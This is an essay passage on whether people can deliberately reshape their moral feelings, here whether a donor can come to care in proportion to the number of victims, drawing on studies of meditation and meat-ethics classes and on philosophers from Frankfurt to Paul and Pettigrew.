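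*Spreading positive change*, a 2023 review of the social benefits of meditation, gives an optimistic account. It cites work by Böckler and colleagues, who found that people did more to help others for altruistic reasons after compassion-based practice in a program lasting up to nine months. It also cites experiments in which people new to meditation behaved more helpfully after a single session of a few minutes.

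The short experiments raise a doubt about the long ones. A few minutes is very little time to form a disposition, but it is enough to put someone in a pleasant mood or let her guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Both could also happen in a nine-month program.

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) pooled randomized trials with healthy adults to see how well such results held up. Overall, meditation produced a moderate improvement. Measures of compassion and empathy rose, but the researchers found no effect on aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others. Compassion rose only when one of the study's own authors had taught the meditation, and when the comparison group had been on a waiting list rather than doing another activity. A teacher who believes in the method may inspire people, or may make it obvious what they are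 supposed to report, and people on a waiting list have no reason to expect to become kinder.

Kreplin and colleagues leave it uncertain whether meditation itself changes feelings, or whether enthusiasm and attention do. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to be more compassionate, since she could find an enthusiastic teacher. The donor has a further difficulty, because the exercises teach people to extend concern to new kinds of people, from friends to strangers and then to enemies. A donor who learns to feel for a stranger what she feels for a friend cares more about one distant child, but she still hasn't learned to feel more for a thousand distant children than for one.

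### What a class on meat did to lunch

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer disagreed about whether studying ethics changes what students do. Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for arguing against eating meat, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it at about the same rate.

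Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested the effect of ethics teaching on 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Roughly half of the students read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms. The rest had a similar lesson based on an article by Singer about giving to charity. About a week later, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second.

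The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for students who paid with their university cards. These receipts are valuable because people often misreport what they eat.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report a second trial, which they ran with 730 students in the fall of 2019. This time they asked for opinions before and after the class, and the share who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent. They also describe a similar trial by the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante at Occidental College, where students heard roughly 55 minutes of material on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet.

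| Trial | Students with receipts | Purchases with meat, taught group | Purchases with meat, comparison group | Duration of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riverside, 2017 | 495 in all | 52% before, 45% after | 52% before, 52% after | at least several weeks |
| Riverside, 2019 | 113 taught, 226 not | 51% before, 42% after | 52% before, 53% after | still present in about two months of receipts |
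| Occidental College | 215 in all | about 58% before, 54% after | steady at 65–67% | gone by the end of the academic year |

The Riverside figures cover purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most drinks and small snacks. Three trials with the same result make it fairly safe to say that a class on meat can change what students buy. But neither Riverside trial assigned all its students strictly at random, and the comparison group in 2019 came from outside the classes. In 2017 the researchers also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used it, and 10 percent of them chose a meal without meat, whichever topic they had studied.

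The drop came from many students buying meat a little less often. Hardly any became vegetarian. Among the students in 2017 with enough receipts to judge, the researchers found one who bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food afterwards.

Students changed both their judgments and their purchases, but the two were only loosely connected. In the first trial, the correlation between a student's opinion of factory-farmed meat and the share of her later purchases that contained meat was −0.13, which means opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in that share. In the second trial, students who called such meat unethical still had meat in 35 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 percent for students who did not. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have bought less meat without changing their minds, perhaps because ham now seemed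 less appealing or because others in the room had made vegetarianism look normal.

The second trial included a partial test of this. Half of the discussion groups began with the film, and the other half skipped it and kept the discussion fairly unemotional. Afterwards, 51 percent of the students in the film groups and 56 percent of the others called factory-farmed meat unethical, a difference that could be chance. Meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of all purchases in the film groups and from 30 to 25 percent in the others. The film seems to have added nothing to the argument's effect on students' opinions, but it may have strengthened the effect on their purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues rightly treat this as unsettled, because they had receipts from only 56 and 57 students in the two conditions.

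Neither Riverside trial measured what the students felt. The closest question asked whether they *should* feel guilty if they ate factory-farmed animals, and in 2019 the share who agreed rose from 32 to 42 percent. When someone comes to see a matter of taste as a matter of right and wrong, psychologists call it moralization, and believing that one should feel guilty is a typical sign of it. Something like this seems to have happened to about one student in ten. But these students reported a judgment about a feeling, not the feeling itself. Like the donor, a student can sincerely think she ought to feel guilty and still enjoy her hamburger.

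Even the change in judgment is hard to control. In 2017 the share who called factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27 percent among one teaching assistant's students to 59 percent among another's, although they all had the same article to read. Someone who signs up for such a class can expect to be pushed in a certain direction, on average, but she can't choose how far.

### Does an argument for giving work as well?

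The students in the 2017 comparison group had read an article by Singer that was much closer to the donor's concerns. Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty. Afterwards, these students were no more critical of luxury spending than the students who had read about meat, and they reported a weaker intention to avoid it. The difference in intention was about a quarter of a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance. They may have resented the challenge, or realized what giving up luxuries would involve, since Singer counts spending $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

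Moral argument was more effective when people could act on it by donating. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested another of Singer's arguments, that someone who would wade into a shallow pond to rescue a drowning child should also help distant children. The researchers added that evolution may explain why we favor nearby victims, and that this is no reason to trust the preference. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect was not significantly different from that of a picture of a single child in need.

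These results are compatible, because an argument can prompt people to give immediately without changing their general view of luxuries a week later. It is less clear what the donor could gain from hearing more arguments. The students who changed their minds about meat acquired a new moral belief, but she already has the belief and lacks the feeling.

### Can anyone learn to feel in proportion to numbers?

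The most direct approach would be to tell people about the mistake. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) did something like this in *Sympathy and callousness*, where they taught people that donors favor identified victims over statistical ones. These people then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. It is uncertain how far to trust this result, since Maier, Wong and Feldman did not find the original preference for identified victims when they repeated the study.

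Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, tested whether deliberation changes how much people give to one child compared with eight. They told 245 Israeli students about either one child with cancer or eight, and asked how much of a possible prize of 100 shekels they would give. Students who answered straight away gave an average of 65 shekels for the one child and 39 for the eight. The researchers first told other students to rely only on rational considerations, or asked them to rate how much various factors, including the number of children, ought to count. Together, these students gave an average of 47 shekels for one child and 52 for eight. The drop from 65 to 47 is statistically reliable, but the rise from 39 to 52 may be chance. In a Swedish sample of 655 people, those who answered straight away were also more willing to give to one child than to eight,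 and deliberation again removed the difference.

Deliberation stopped people from favoring a single child, mostly by making them less generous to that child. It did not get them to give significantly more for eight children than for one, let alone eight times as much. A donor who used this method could come to care less about the child in the hospital without caring any more about the thousand.

*The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* (2022) reports a somewhat more encouraging result. People who saw one sea turtle in danger in virtual reality gave an average of $2.90 to protect turtles, while people who saw seven gave $1.86. In later experiments, participants experienced the scene from inside a turtle's body, and the paper reports that this could offset the decline. As with Cameron and Payne's instruction, offsetting a decline falls far short of making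 people care seven times as much about seven victims.

The best results in getting people to respond to numbers come from unit asking, in which people say what they would give to one member of a group before they say what they would give to the whole group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes a test with almost 2,000 Americans, who read about a kindergarten with either 20 or 200 poor children. For some participants, the first question was about five children instead of one. The last column of the table below is an extrapolation, which assumes that the growth between 20 and 200 children is the same for every tenfold increase from one child to a thousand.

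| | Average offer for 20 children | Average offer for 200 children | Growth | Growth from 1 child to 1,000, at the same rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked only about the whole group | $39 | $75 | 1.9 times | about 7 times |
| Asked first about one or five children | $63 | $204 | 3.2 times | about 34 times |
| Multiplying | | | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Even if the donor's feelings followed the middle row exactly, she would choose the hospital, at 0.9, over the campaign, at 0.34. The real figure may be even lower, because the $204 is an average of hypothetical offers that varied enormously, and a few very large offers can raise such an average.

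There is also no sign that unit asking works by changing feelings. In a separate study, 596 people rated seven kinds of emotional reaction to the appeal for 20 children, and the extra question had no detectable effect on any of them. The study that compared 20 children with 200 did not ask about feelings. People probably notice that after offering, say, $5 for one child, they would look inconsistent if they offered $10 for 200. A donor can use the method whenever she writes a check, but it seems to change the amount she gives without changing how she feels.

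No one appears to have tested whether weeks of practice can make people's feelings grow with the number of victims. To test this well, researchers would need to ask separate groups about one, ten, a hundred and a thousand victims, since people who see several numbers together may adjust their answers to look consistent. They would also need to record feelings as well as offers, and to ask again some months later, because the Occidental students had gone back to their usual lunches by the end of the year. Without such a trial, the donor can't predict what this practice would do to her.

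## Must an agent already judge a change right before making it?

Suppose a drug company offers the donor a safe, permanent pill that will make her concern grow in exact proportion to the number of people at risk. According to Sawin's prior-judgment claim, she will deliberately take it only if she already believes that taking it is right. He uses the claim to argue that a moral belief is more than a report of what someone feels.

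### Sawin's argument in steps

Sawin makes the argument in a few sentences about himself. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. What he cares about is an emotional matter, and at present he does not care a thousand times as much about a thousand people as about one.
2. Accepting that multiplying is correct will not by itself change what he cares about.
3. So if he expects his feelings to follow multiplication one day, he must expect to change them deliberately.
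4. He would deliberately change them only if he believed the change was right.
5. He cannot base that belief on the new feelings, because he does not have them yet.
6. So he would hold a belief about what is right that comes before the feelings and does not report them.

Anyone who thinks choices count as caring will reject step 1, since on that view someone who has used multiplication for years to decide how much to give already cares in proportion to the numbers. If we accept Sawin's emotional sense of caring, step 2 is a reasonable prediction about most people. It fits the donor's case and the experiments in which deliberation made people less generous to one child but not significantly more generous to eight.

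Step 3 is incomplete, because feelings also change by accident and as side effects. Someone who starts taking citalopram for depression may know that it could alter how she weighs harm, but she doesn't intend that change in her moral feelings. Sawin would have to add that he expects no accident or side effect to make his feelings exactly proportional to numbers. That assumption seems safe, because either would be unlikely to produce such an exact ratio.

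Step 5 isn't always true, because people have sometimes had the feelings before. A nurse who has grown numb after ten years on a cancer ward can remember how she used to feel about her patients and want those feelings back. Even when the feelings would be new, step 6 doesn't follow. The donor has other feelings now, and one of them may be shame at her indifference. If shame makes her take the pill, her motive comes before the new feelings, but nobody has yet shown that the motive is a belief.

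### What "right" could mean

Step 4 is the prior-judgment claim itself, and its truth depends on what we mean by judging a change right.

Judging a change right could mean believing that it is morally right. Suppose a debt collector pities the families he calls and thinks he ought to pity them. Pity costs him commission, so every morning he practices thinking of the families as case numbers, until he no longer feels anything for them. He has deliberately changed an emotional disposition while believing that this was wrong. Most people know from their own lives that someone can act this way without secretly approving of it. But Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that anyone knowingly chooses the worse course, and someone who agrees with him could insist that the collector secretly approves of what he is doing.

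We could instead mean that the change best satisfies the agent's present desires. If we infer what people most want from what they do, this is true by definition. The collector hardened himself, so that must be what he most wanted. If we count only the desires that someone would stand by on calm reflection, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it is probably false. A man on a night out may take a drug that he knows will make him care less about his daughter, while thinking that he is making a terrible mistake.

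Judging a change right could also mean thinking the new attitude will be useful. This covers the billionaire's million and the pill for stage fright. It doesn't cover a dying woman who works to forgive her brother because he never deserved her resentment, and who doesn't expect forgiving him to benefit anyone.

| | Believes the change is morally right | Wants it most, going by what he or she does | Believes the change is useful |
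| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The donor, if she takes the pill because a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one | yes | yes | perhaps |
| The debt collector | no | yes | yes |
| The dying woman | yes | yes | no |

Every entry in the middle column is "yes" because the column's heading rules out any other answer. Sawin needs the moral reading, because an agent who just does what she most wants might have no moral beliefs. The debt collector shows that the moral reading is false as a claim about every agent, but Sawin was talking about himself. If even one person would change his feelings because he believed it was right, then moral beliefs sometimes have effects that future feelings can't explain. It is still unclear whether the belief or some present desire produces those effects.

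### Gandhi's pill and the allergy pill

Yudkowsky's best-known example of self-modification is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he predicts that he would then murder people, and he regards their deaths as bad. It makes no difference that the later Gandhi might be delighted, because the present Gandhi is the one deciding.

Gandhi doesn't need a moral belief to reason this way. He needs a desire that people not be murdered and an accurate idea of what the pill does. A stamp collector who cared about nothing but his collection would refuse a pill for indifference to stamps on the same grounds. The example therefore supports the claim that agents judge changes by their present desires, which is weaker than what Sawin needs. (Whether a machine would reason like this is a question about how it makes decisions.)

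An agent's present desires also give it limited protection against a series of small changes. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent more murderous. He could do a great deal of good with the money, and the new Gandhi, at 99 percent, might behave almost exactly like the old one. Suppose each version of Gandhi will accept becoming up to 5 percent more murderous. The original takes five pills and stops at 95 percent. The 95-percent Gandhi accepts another five and goes down to 90, and after twenty rounds nothing of the original is left. Each version approved of its change by its own values, but the original would have been horrified by the outcome. The post suggests that Gandhi pick a line, such as 95 percent, and commit never to cross it. He has to do this before he takes any pills, because later versions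 will see less need for it.

Another LessWrong post, *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, contrasts Gandhi with a person who has a pollen allergy and would gladly take a pill to stop caring about pollen. It asks whether our willingness to change a concern shows whether its object matters morally. The allergic person still wouldn't switch off her whole immune system, because it defends her against infections. The post's author maintains computer systems for a living and compares moral impulses to the alerts that wake him at night. He wants to remove false alarms and add alarms for failures the system misses, but he doesn't want to turn the system off. In the same way, someone might train herself to stop feeling proud of gifts to a useless charity.

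The donor's feelings resemble a monitoring system that sends the same single alert whether one server has failed or a thousand. An engineer would repair that system without hesitation, because the number of failed servers is a fact and the engineer knows what the alerts are for. The donor can count children just as easily, but people disagree about what her feelings are for.

Readers of the post objected that the allergy drug doesn't change what anyone ultimately values. The allergic person cared about pollen only because sneezing made it hard to think. The drug stops the sneezing by changing her body, much as closing a window would stop it by keeping pollen out. Gandhi's pill, however, would change his utility function, the rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes he prefers. A better counterpart to his pill would be one for a woman who envies her sister's success,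 hates being envious, and would be glad to lose the feeling. She would be giving up something she feels but does not endorse.

Willingness to change is also a poor test of moral importance when a lot is at stake. One reader imagines someone who will kill twenty people unless Gandhi takes the murder pill. The reader thinks Gandhi would probably still refuse, because he would do so much harm over the rest of his life. But the same reasoning could favor taking the pill. If Gandhi expected to kill two people before the police caught him, taking it would save eighteen lives on balance, and his choice would hardly mean he had stopped thinking that murder matters. The reader also points out that people refuse to change many morally unimportant parts of themselves just because they're afraid of breaking something else.

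Another reader worries that people who change their feelings to fit a judgment, as the donor would, may remove a feeling that could have helped them see the judgment was wrong. For example, someone who decides that eating meat is fine might want to get rid of her revulsion at slaughter, and someone who decides it is wrong might want to get rid of her taste for steak. Either could change her mind later, after the feeling was gone.

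### Is it enough to want to want something?

The envious woman wants not to be envious. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that desires about one's own desires distinguish a person from an animal or a small child. His main example is an unwilling drug addict. The addict has two first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain from taking it, and a second-order desire that the desire to refrain be the one that moves him.

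The donor may be in a similar position. She wants to care about the thousand in proportion to their number, so she takes the pill. On this account, she needs a desire about her feelings and a belief about what the pill does, but not Sawin's moral belief. Frankfurt explicitly allows second-order desires that have nothing to do with morality. A person may form them carelessly or for no particular reason.

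Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but does not want to act on it. The donor may be like him. If she already uses multiplication to decide how much to give, she may want the stronger feeling without needing it to make her give, perhaps because she is ashamed to write a large check to people she feels nothing for.

A second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's other desires, is still only a desire. A debt collector may want to be rid of his pity, even though it may be the best thing about him. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked why a desire should represent what a person really wants merely because it is about her other desires. If she also wants to lose that desire, it isn't obvious which of the two she should side with. Watson thought that what she judges to be good matters more than whether a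 desire is about other desires.

We can at least tell the two explanations apart by asking what would make the donor stop wanting to take the pill. Suppose a friend persuades her that a thousand deaths are not a thousand times as bad as one. If she immediately loses interest, her wish to change depended on her moral belief. If she still longs to feel more for crowds, much as the addict still longs for his drug, her wish depended little on that belief. Sawin's description of himself suggests that he would lose interest. An expressivist will accept all of this but add that the friend has changed one of her attitudes rather than a belief, so the test can't settle whether a moral judgment is a belief or an attitude.

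### Do motives follow moral beliefs?

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that in good people, moral judgments and motives change together. In his example, you have always planned to vote for the libertarians because you think that is right. Shortly before the election, a friend convinces you that you ought to vote for the social democrats. If you are a good person and not weak-willed, you will now want to vote for them, and if someone else persuades you to return to your old view, your motive will change again.

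Smith considers two explanations for why a good person's motives change when her moral judgments do. Perhaps judging that something is right brings a motive with it, at least in anyone thinking rationally. Or perhaps a good person has a permanent desire to do whatever is right, so she wants to do whatever she currently believes is right. Smith rejects the second explanation because such a person would care about her children, her friends and honesty only as ways of doing the right thing, which he calls a fetish. Williams had made a similar complaint about a man who can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife after reflecting that morality permits it. Williams points out that she might have hoped he would save her because she was his wife.

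This supports Sawin by making moral belief central to explaining why people change. But if motives follow beliefs automatically in good people, they don't need to modify themselves, and step 2 is false of them. For example, a good donor would have come to care about the thousand on the evening she finished her calculation.

Smith's claim, however, is about motivation to act, not the strength of a feeling. The donor may be fully motivated to pay for the campaign and still feel the same as before. Even moral judgment and action seem only loosely connected in ordinary people. Schwitzgebel's students who called factory-farmed meat unethical still bought a good deal of meat. Smith can reply that some of these students were weak-willed. But if he says this about everyone whose motivation falls short of their judgment, no evidence could count against his claim.

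A donor who takes the pill because it is right needs that motive only until she swallows it. From then on she cares about the children directly, so Smith's complaint about fetishes, that she is concerned with her own correctness rather than with the children, applies at most until then. There is also nothing odd about the numb nurse who thinks she ought to feel more for her patients and goes on leave in the hope that she will. In reply to Smith, James Dreier made a related suggestion, that a good person might have a second-order desire to want whatever is right. This combines Frankfurt's second-order desire with Sawin's belief, because the person changes out of that desire and uses the belief to choose which change to make.

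On LessWrong, a contributor posting as Jack suggested that moral statements express a person's preferences as they feel from the inside, rather than describing anything. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics on the site, answered that people can reflect on their emotions and sometimes override them, or even change how they work, and that this would be impossible if emotions directly expressed a person's utility function.

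Jack doubted that deliberation ever does this directly. He thought that it usually changes someone's beliefs about the facts, and that her feelings then follow, as the hiker's fear fades when she learns that her snake is a rope. When someone's values change without her learning any new facts, he suspected that the cause was internal, such as a change in hormones, and that she invented an argument afterwards to explain the change.

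Wei Dai described a man who had talked himself into utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being. The man stopped supporting charities that seemed to him like rescuing lost puppies, gave up volunteering to earn and donate money instead, and then struggled with procrastination and a wish to escape. Wei Dai presumed that the man still had warm feelings about puppies but was overriding them. Jack replied that such people are rare and that LessWrong readers are not typical. He added that the most powerful arguments in ethics use stories that arouse emotion.

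The man's case suggests that deliberation can change a decision procedure, which is less than Wei Dai wanted to show. It is weak evidence that deliberation changes feelings, since the man's resistance seems to come from feelings that did not change. The experiments don't settle the disagreement either. The article that turned students against factory-farmed meat described how farmers keep the animals, so Jack could attribute its effect to new facts. Singer's pond argument persuaded people to donate while telling them little new about distant children, but it also asked them to imagine a child drowning. A decisive experiment would test whether an argument that gave readers no new facts and aroused no emotion in them could still change their later feelings.

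The donor herself is a harder case for Jack's account. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some people consistently judge that their morality moves them too little, and others that it moves them too much. If moral beliefs merely reflected a person's present emotions, it is hard to see how anyone could make these judgments. Jack could answer that the donor has a second, calmer emotion about numbers and that her moral belief reflects that one, but he would then need to explain why she identifies with the calmer emotion and treats the more vivid one as a mistake.

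### Huckleberry Finn

Everyone considered so far has sensible moral beliefs, unlike Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps an enslaved man named Jim escape down the Mississippi. Huck has absorbed the morality of his town, so he believes he is stealing Jim from Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim. He says the man is white, and feels that he has done wrong.

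Jonathan Bennett, the philosopher who invented the Credamites, used this episode in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. On his reading, Huck has no reasons to set against his principles, only a strong feeling. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks that Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself during the journey, as he hears Jim talk about his hopes and family and sees his kindness. In her view, when Huck protects Jim, he is responding to the facts that make betraying him wrong, although he couldn't say so and would deny that those facts had anything to do with right and wrong. Arpaly concludes that Huck deserves moral credit for protecting Jim, even though he acts against his own judgment.

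If Huck were offered a pill that would end his fondness for Jim, his own moral beliefs would require him to take it. His feelings would then match his principles, and he would have satisfied the prior-judgment claim on its moral reading, but Jim would go back to slavery. So a change that someone sincerely judges right may not be an improvement. Huck's feelings arguably reflect a better understanding of Jim than his principles do, because they formed in Jim's company on the raft, while his principles came from people who had every interest in not knowing Jim.

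Twain's story also contains a deliberate change. Back on the raft, Huck reflects that he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. He sees no point in learning to do right when doing right is troublesome and the reward is the same either way, so he decides that from then on he will do whatever comes handiest. This changes how he makes decisions, though he doesn't think the change is morally right. Like the debt collector, he is a counterexample to the moral reading, but his change is for the better.

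The donor could be in Huck's position without knowing it. Her reluctance to give up the child in the hospital might respond to something her calculation leaves out. But the comparison favors her in one respect, because Huck's feelings came from knowing Jim for a long time, while her flat response to the campaign came from hardly knowing the thousand children. That is a reason to trust his feelings more than hers about crowds, but not a reason to distrust what she feels for the one child.

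### "Shut Up and Divide?"

The donor wants her feelings to be consistent, but she could achieve that in more than one way. Wei Dai raised this problem in a 2010 post called "Shut Up and Divide?", after wondering why he took so little interest in a murder trial that other LessWrong readers found outrageous. He realized that he had been doing the reverse of what Yudkowsky recommends. Yudkowsky started with his concern for one person and scaled it up to all of humanity, while Wei Dai started with his limited concern for humanity and concluded that it made no sense to care much about any random individual. He remarked that both seemed to have largely succeeded in changing their emotions.

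In the donor's more generous pattern, her concern is 1 for one child and 4 for a thousand. To be consistent, she has to give every child the same share of concern. She can multiply, which gives each child 1 and the thousand 1,000, or divide, which leaves the thousand at 4 and gives each child 0.004. Both methods make the thousand count a thousand times as much as the one. Dividing makes the scores of both projects 250 times smaller than multiplying does, so in the original choice the campaign still beats the hospital by the same ratio.

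They differ when saving the children means giving up something else the donor values. Suppose her attachment to each new winter coat has a strength of 0.5, and giving up coats would certainly save the children.

| | Concern for one child | Concern for a thousand children | Most coats she would give up for one | Most coats she would give up for a thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her present feelings | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
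| Multiplying | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Dividing | 0.004 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Giving each child 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Any value between 0.004 and 1 per child would be just as consistent, as the last row shows. In *What ethical principles can we use to decide*, a comment under Wei Dai's post, a reader says that he had followed the rule "Be consistent" long before he heard of multiplying, and that the rule works equally well for dividing. This describes the problem, though he may have meant it as a solution. Dividing is even easier for people than multiplying, because they don't have to feel anything more strongly than they already do.

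Wei Dai also asked why we shouldn't keep our insensitivity to numbers, as we keep our boredom. Someone who would pay $15 to see a film once won't pay $1,500 to see it a hundred times, and no one calls that an error. But the hundredth showing is worth less to her because she has already seen the film, while the hundredth child still needs saving. The comparison would hold if a donor mainly wanted the warm feeling of rescuing somebody, since that feeling may well fade with repetition. If she values the children's survival for its own sake, her boredom doesn't affect the value of the hundredth rescue.

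She might look to her second-order desires to decide. Perhaps she finds that she wants to care more about crowds and has no wish to care less about individuals. But that would be a fact about her, and a person with the opposite wish could divide with the same justification.

Asking how each response came about helps more. People respond far more strongly to faces and stories than to figures, so if the donor met the thousand one by one, she would probably feel about 1 for each, at least until she was exhausted. This suggests that her weak response to the crowd comes from a limit on what she can take in, and that her response to the single child is the better guide. Someone who divides can reply that a photograph of one child also misleads, since it leaves out everyone else in danger. Each side can explain the feeling the other relies on as a distortion, so the donor needs another reason to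 correct one feeling rather than the other.

### What supports the first judgment?

Many philosophers would tell her to look for what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called reflective equilibrium. She starts with her considered judgments, meaning those she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until they all fit together. Nelson Goodman had earlier described people justifying rules of logic the same way, giving up either the rule or the inference when the two conflict, depending on which they are less willing to lose. In the wider version of the method, her moral views also have to fit what she knows about the world, including the research on scope insensitivity.

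The donor is quite sure that she ought to ruin a coat to pull a drowning child out of a pond. If she divides, her concern is 0.004 for the child and 0.5 for the coat, so she should keep the coat dry. She is far more confident about the pond than about any argument for dividing, so she rejects dividing. She is also sure that a child matters no less because other children are in danger. That rules out her present feelings, which give each child a share of 1 when there is one child and 0.004 when there are a thousand. She needs both judgments, because the first is compatible with her insensitivity to crowds and the second with dividing. Together they lead her to multiply, at least when she is choosing whom to rescue.

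She may still have to decide how far to apply the principle of multiplying. Without limits, the principle would require her to give up 2,000 coats for the thousand children and, by the same reasoning, most of what she owns. It would also require her to prefer the torture to the dust specks. She may accept these results, or she may limit the principle, for instance by allowing that morality does not require people to give away nearly everything. Whether she believes taking the pill is right depends on that decision, since a pill that made her feelings strictly proportional would suit the unlimited principle better.

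Someone else, such as Wei Dai, could follow the same method and reach a different conclusion. He might be more certain that he doesn't owe most of his life to strangers than he is of his judgment about the pond, and so give up that judgment. On Yudkowsky's account, each of them may have found out what "should" stands for in his or her own case. On Sawin's account, at least one of them is mistaken, and a belief can fit all of a person's other beliefs and still be false.

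Huck's example makes that possibility hard to dismiss. If he had started only from judgments he was confident about, one of them would have been that Jim belonged to Miss Watson. The method could have corrected him only if he had also counted his reactions to Jim as judgments and let them overturn what the town had taught him. Singer objects more generally that ordinary moral judgments may come from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive, so agreement with them does not support a theory. Yet his own argument about the pond depends on a moral judgment that nearly everybody shares.

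The donor's confidence about the pond probably comes largely from how the thought of a drowning child makes her feel. Sawin's argument allows this, since it shows only that she can't rely on the feelings she would have after taking the pill. She already feels horror at a single drowning child, which the pill would leave as strong as it is now, and that horror can be part of her grounds for thinking that she should feel more for a thousand.

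## Can someone choose values they do not yet hold or understand?

The donor can explain why she ought to feel more for a thousand children than for one, but she has never felt that way. Suppose only her present values can justify taking the pill. If the new way of caring follows from those values, she is hardly acquiring a new value, and if it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Yet people do seem to take on new values deliberately and for reasons, such as when they take courses to learn to love music that bores them or enter monasteries hoping to care less about money.

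### A number missing from the calculation

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like when you could not have learned it any other way, and also changes what you care about at the deepest level. In her example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You would gain astonishing powers, and every vampire you ask is delighted with the change, including a friend who knows you well and used to find drinking blood disgusting. You are also told that you have to become a vampire to understand what is good about it. Tasting durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches you what it tastes like but probably doesn't change your values. Having a first child often teaches you what being a parent is like and changes your values too.

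In the standard theory of rational choice, you score each option by its expected utility, which you get by multiplying the utility you give each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a woman is sure she could have a child and sets the value of her life without one at 0.

| | Probability of the outcome | Her utility for the outcome | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
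| Have a child | 1 | ? | ? |
| Remain childless | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to Paul, a woman deciding whether to have her first child can't work out how good parenthood would be for her by imagining it, because she has never had an experience like it. Parenthood may also change her, so even if she could preview a week of broken nights, she might hate now what she would later gladly put up with.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, answers that decision theory can already handle this kind of ignorance. A woman who doesn't know her utility for being a parent can assign probabilities to the values it might have. He supposes that 10 percent of parents value the experience at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If she has nothing else to go on, her expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8, so she should remain childless. Although 70 percent of the parents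 in this example are glad they had children, the other 30 percent are unhappy enough to make the expected utility negative.

Paul thinks that someone who chose like this would be letting other people's data determine the course of her life. Pettigrew replies that the woman consults other parents only because their reports are evidence about what she herself will value. He contrasts her with someone who adopts society's moral views because they can't make up their own mind. His reply seems right, and she could improve the evidence by asking parents who used to resemble her. Paul suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover who you would become. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that matters about being a parent, and he sees no more reason to consider only discovery than to consider only the moral value of having a child.

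The donor could ask people who took the pill in the drug company's trials. They will probably say they are glad they took it, but they now care about crowds in the way that makes the pill seem like a good idea. People who had taken a pill that made them indifferent to strangers might be equally glad. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew attributes a similar worry to Cass Sunstein and Paul. When someone nudges us into an experience that changes our values, we may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change.

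One of Pettigrew's examples shows how "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. This is a poor reason to conceive now, because it leaves out what she values today, and if she waited, she would be glad of that too.

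The donor should therefore give little weight to the volunteers' approval. She can still learn from facts about them that don't depend on it, such as whether they can sleep or keep a job and how much they give away, and she may not need to know much more. Paul's problem arises when a choice depends on what the new life will be like, but the donor wants to take the pill because she thinks a thousand deaths merit far more concern than one. Similarly, a man can volunteer for a war because he believes the cause is just, without knowing what battle is like. He still needs some idea of whether he will be of any use, just as she needs to know whether reading about an earthquake would leave her unable to do anything for days.

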